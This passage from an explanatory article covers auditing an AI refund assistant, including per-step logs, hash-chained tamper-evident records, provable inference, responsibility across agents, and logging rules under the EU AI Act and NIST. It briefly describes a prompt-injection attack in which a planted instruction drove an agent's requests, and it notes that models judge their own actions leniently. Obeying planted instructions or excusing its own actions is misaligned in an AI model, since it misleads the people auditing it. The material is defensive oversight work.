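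The modular assistant can record each crossing between components:

```
14:02:03  orchestrator     case=9917  email received, sender verified
14:02:05  email reader     case=9917  order=48231  type=refund
14:02:06  orchestrator     case=9917  order 48231: returned, paid 180.00
14:02:07  policy gate      case=9917  allowed by rule "returned", rules v12
                                      approver: rule only, no clerk
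14:02:08  payment program  case=9917  paid 180.00, approval 5521 now used
```

The auditor opens the email, sees two order numbers and finds that the reader returned the wrong one at 14:02:05. Every later step followed the rules. This suggests two fixes. The orchestrator can send a clerk any email that mentions several orders, and the warehouse can give repairs their own status.

Chu proposes a minimal record for each step an agent takes, though nobody has validated it. Adapted to the shop, it would have these fields:

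| Field | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time, case number, step number and preceding step | The order of events, and which records belong together |
| The customer, the component and the organisation running it | On whose behalf the component acted |
| Versions of the model, prompt, rules and tools | Whether a recent change caused the fault |
| Each input, with its source and how far the shop trusts it | Whether a stranger's text reached this step |
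| The values passed on | Where a wrong value entered |
| The rule applied, or the person who approved | Who or what authorised the action |
| The action, its result and whether anyone can undo it | What happened, and how urgent a correction is |
| A signature or a link to the previous record | Whether anyone has changed the record since |

The model version is hard to confirm if a supplier runs the model, because the shop can log only what the supplier reports. Chu suggests certificates in which the supplier vouches for the version, but the shop would still have to trust the supplier. Anthropic and its collaborators have built a prototype that removes much of the need for this trust. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific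 reply. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, checking a proof took about 17 seconds, but generating replies with proofs needed about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use. An auditor could use the proof to identify which model read the email, but not to show that the model misread it.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is poor evidence if the person under investigation could have edited it. The usual safeguard is a hash chain. If *rᵢ* is the content of record *i* and H is a hash function, the log stores with each record the value

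hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, rᵢ).

In a hash-chained log, each record's hash depends on the one before it, so changing an old record breaks the chain from that point on. *aiAuthZ* (2026) logs every decision about an agent's tool calls this way. A program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break, including whether a row is missing or altered. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) logs events such as deployments in much the same way, so an auditor can list every approval a model received before it went live.

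An administrator who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash, and the forged chain will pass the check. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets the operator copy the latest hash to an outside store that nobody can overwrite, so a forged log would no longer match the copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) publishes such hashes on a blockchain. The shop could get much the same protection by sending the latest hash to its outside accountant every day, although this would not protect records added since the last copy.

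A hash chain protects only what the components wrote, so if a component records a false value, the chain preserves it. If the log drops a record before adding it to the chain, as Jing's unprotected log did when several processes wrote at once, there may be no gap for the checker to find. Several writers can also split the chain by linking their records to the same predecessor, so the shop needs one process that puts all the records in order.

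### Who was responsible?

Signed records can help when one agent passes work to another. *AUDITA* (2026) describes PeerReview, an earlier system in which every computer on a network signs its messages and keeps them in a tamper-evident log that others audit. The audit ties any fault it detects to a computer that misbehaved, and a computer that behaved correctly can always disprove a false accusation. *AUDITA* tries to extend this protection against false accusations to degrees of responsibility for a bad outcome.

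The randomness of language models complicates this. Later accountability systems recorded a program's random choices along with its inputs. *AUDITA*'s records accordingly include the random seed and a hash of the model. A shop that rents its model cannot compute that hash because it does not have the weights.

Delegated tokens can show whose authority each request relied on, but someone else may have caused the request. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack on the job applicants' details, a log of signed requests would trace the notification agent's request back through the orchestrator to the user, all with valid authority. The auditor would find the planted instruction only if the log also recorded where the data in each request came from.

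Chu describes the legal side of the same difficulty. Responsibility for a harmful act may be spread across the model's developer, the company that configured the agent, the user and the suppliers of its tools, and an attacker can design an attack to spread it further.

### Why not ask the model?

If an auditor asked the reader why it chose order 48231, the reader would probably give a plausible answer, but that answer would be new text predicted from the context the auditor supplied. The model keeps no record of the computation that picked the order. Asking within the original conversation may make the answer worse. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged actions more leniently when they had just taken them.

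Chu cites research showing that common methods of looking inside a model, such as displaying which words it attended to, cannot explain an agent's behaviour over many steps. Explaining one step requires a causal analysis of everything that led up to it.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The shop can run the saved email through the same version of the reader 50 times, then delete the sentence about the coffee machine and run it another 50 times. If the reader returns 48231 in 30 of the first runs and none of the second, the sentence very probably caused the mistake. This is easy in the modular design because the reader's context holds only its instructions and one email. In the monolithic version, the auditor would also have to reproduce every tool result.

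### What the law and the standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026*, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that Article 12 does not prescribe hash chains or other cryptographic protection.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted on 8 July, sets new dates for the chapter's sections on high-risk systems, including Article 12. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities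 must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator who splits an old monolithic system into compartments after the relevant date might therefore bring it under the Act.

As Chu points out, most agents will fall outside these rules because Annex III lists uses rather than agents as a category. The shop's refund assistant probably will too. Chu also objects that the Act does not require logs detailed enough to trace a harmful result through many tool calls. Engineers have begun to fill that gap with a draft format for hash-chained agent records at the IETF, which sets internet standards. *AUDITA* criticises the draft for assuming a single writer and not tracking where data came from.

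NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls* is more specific about protecting logs. Control AU-9, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, requires an organisation to protect its audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named staff when it detects any of these. The control applies at all three of NIST's impact levels: low, moderate and high. Open Security Architecture lists the optional and additional measures:

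- Moderate and high impact: only a chosen subset of privileged users may manage logging.
- High impact only: the organisation keeps records on a physically different system and protects them cryptographically.
- Optional at every level: the organisation writes records to media that cannot be overwritten, or requires two people to approve moving or deleting them.

The restriction on privileged users applies AC-5's separation of duties to logs, and *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* refers to AC-5. At the shop, whoever edits the gate's refund rules should have no control over its log. In the modular version, each component can also have permission to add records but not to change or delete them, which is harder to arrange when one service account does everything.

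### The cost of recording every crossing

Storing the text takes little space. If the shop handles 1,000 emails a day and saves 20 kilobytes for each of two model calls per email, the log grows by about 15 gigabytes a year. Cryptographic proofs of which model answered would take far more space. FlashProve's proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and at that size the same 2,000 daily calls would produce nearly 38 gigabytes a day.

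The greater drawback is the risk to privacy, because the order database's access rules do not cover the copies of customers' details in the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* leaves confidentiality out of scope for its prototype, and says that logs with sensitive contents would also need encryption and access controls.

Deleting old entries would break a simple hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive contents and calculating each row's hash from the decision and a digest (a hash of the contents). After the retention period, it clears the encrypted contents but keeps the row, and records the deletion in the chain. The chain still verifies, and the log still proves that the gate allowed a $180 refund. Anyone who sees a plain hash of something short, such as a postcode, can recover it by hashing every possible postcode and comparing the results.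 Including a secret key when calculating the digest prevents this.

Once an email's contents are deleted, nobody can check what the customer wrote. In the coffee machine case, the auditor would see that the reader returned order 48231, but not whether the email also mentioned the kettle. The shop should therefore keep the emails for at least as long as customers can dispute a payment, and give fewer people access to them than to the rest of the log.
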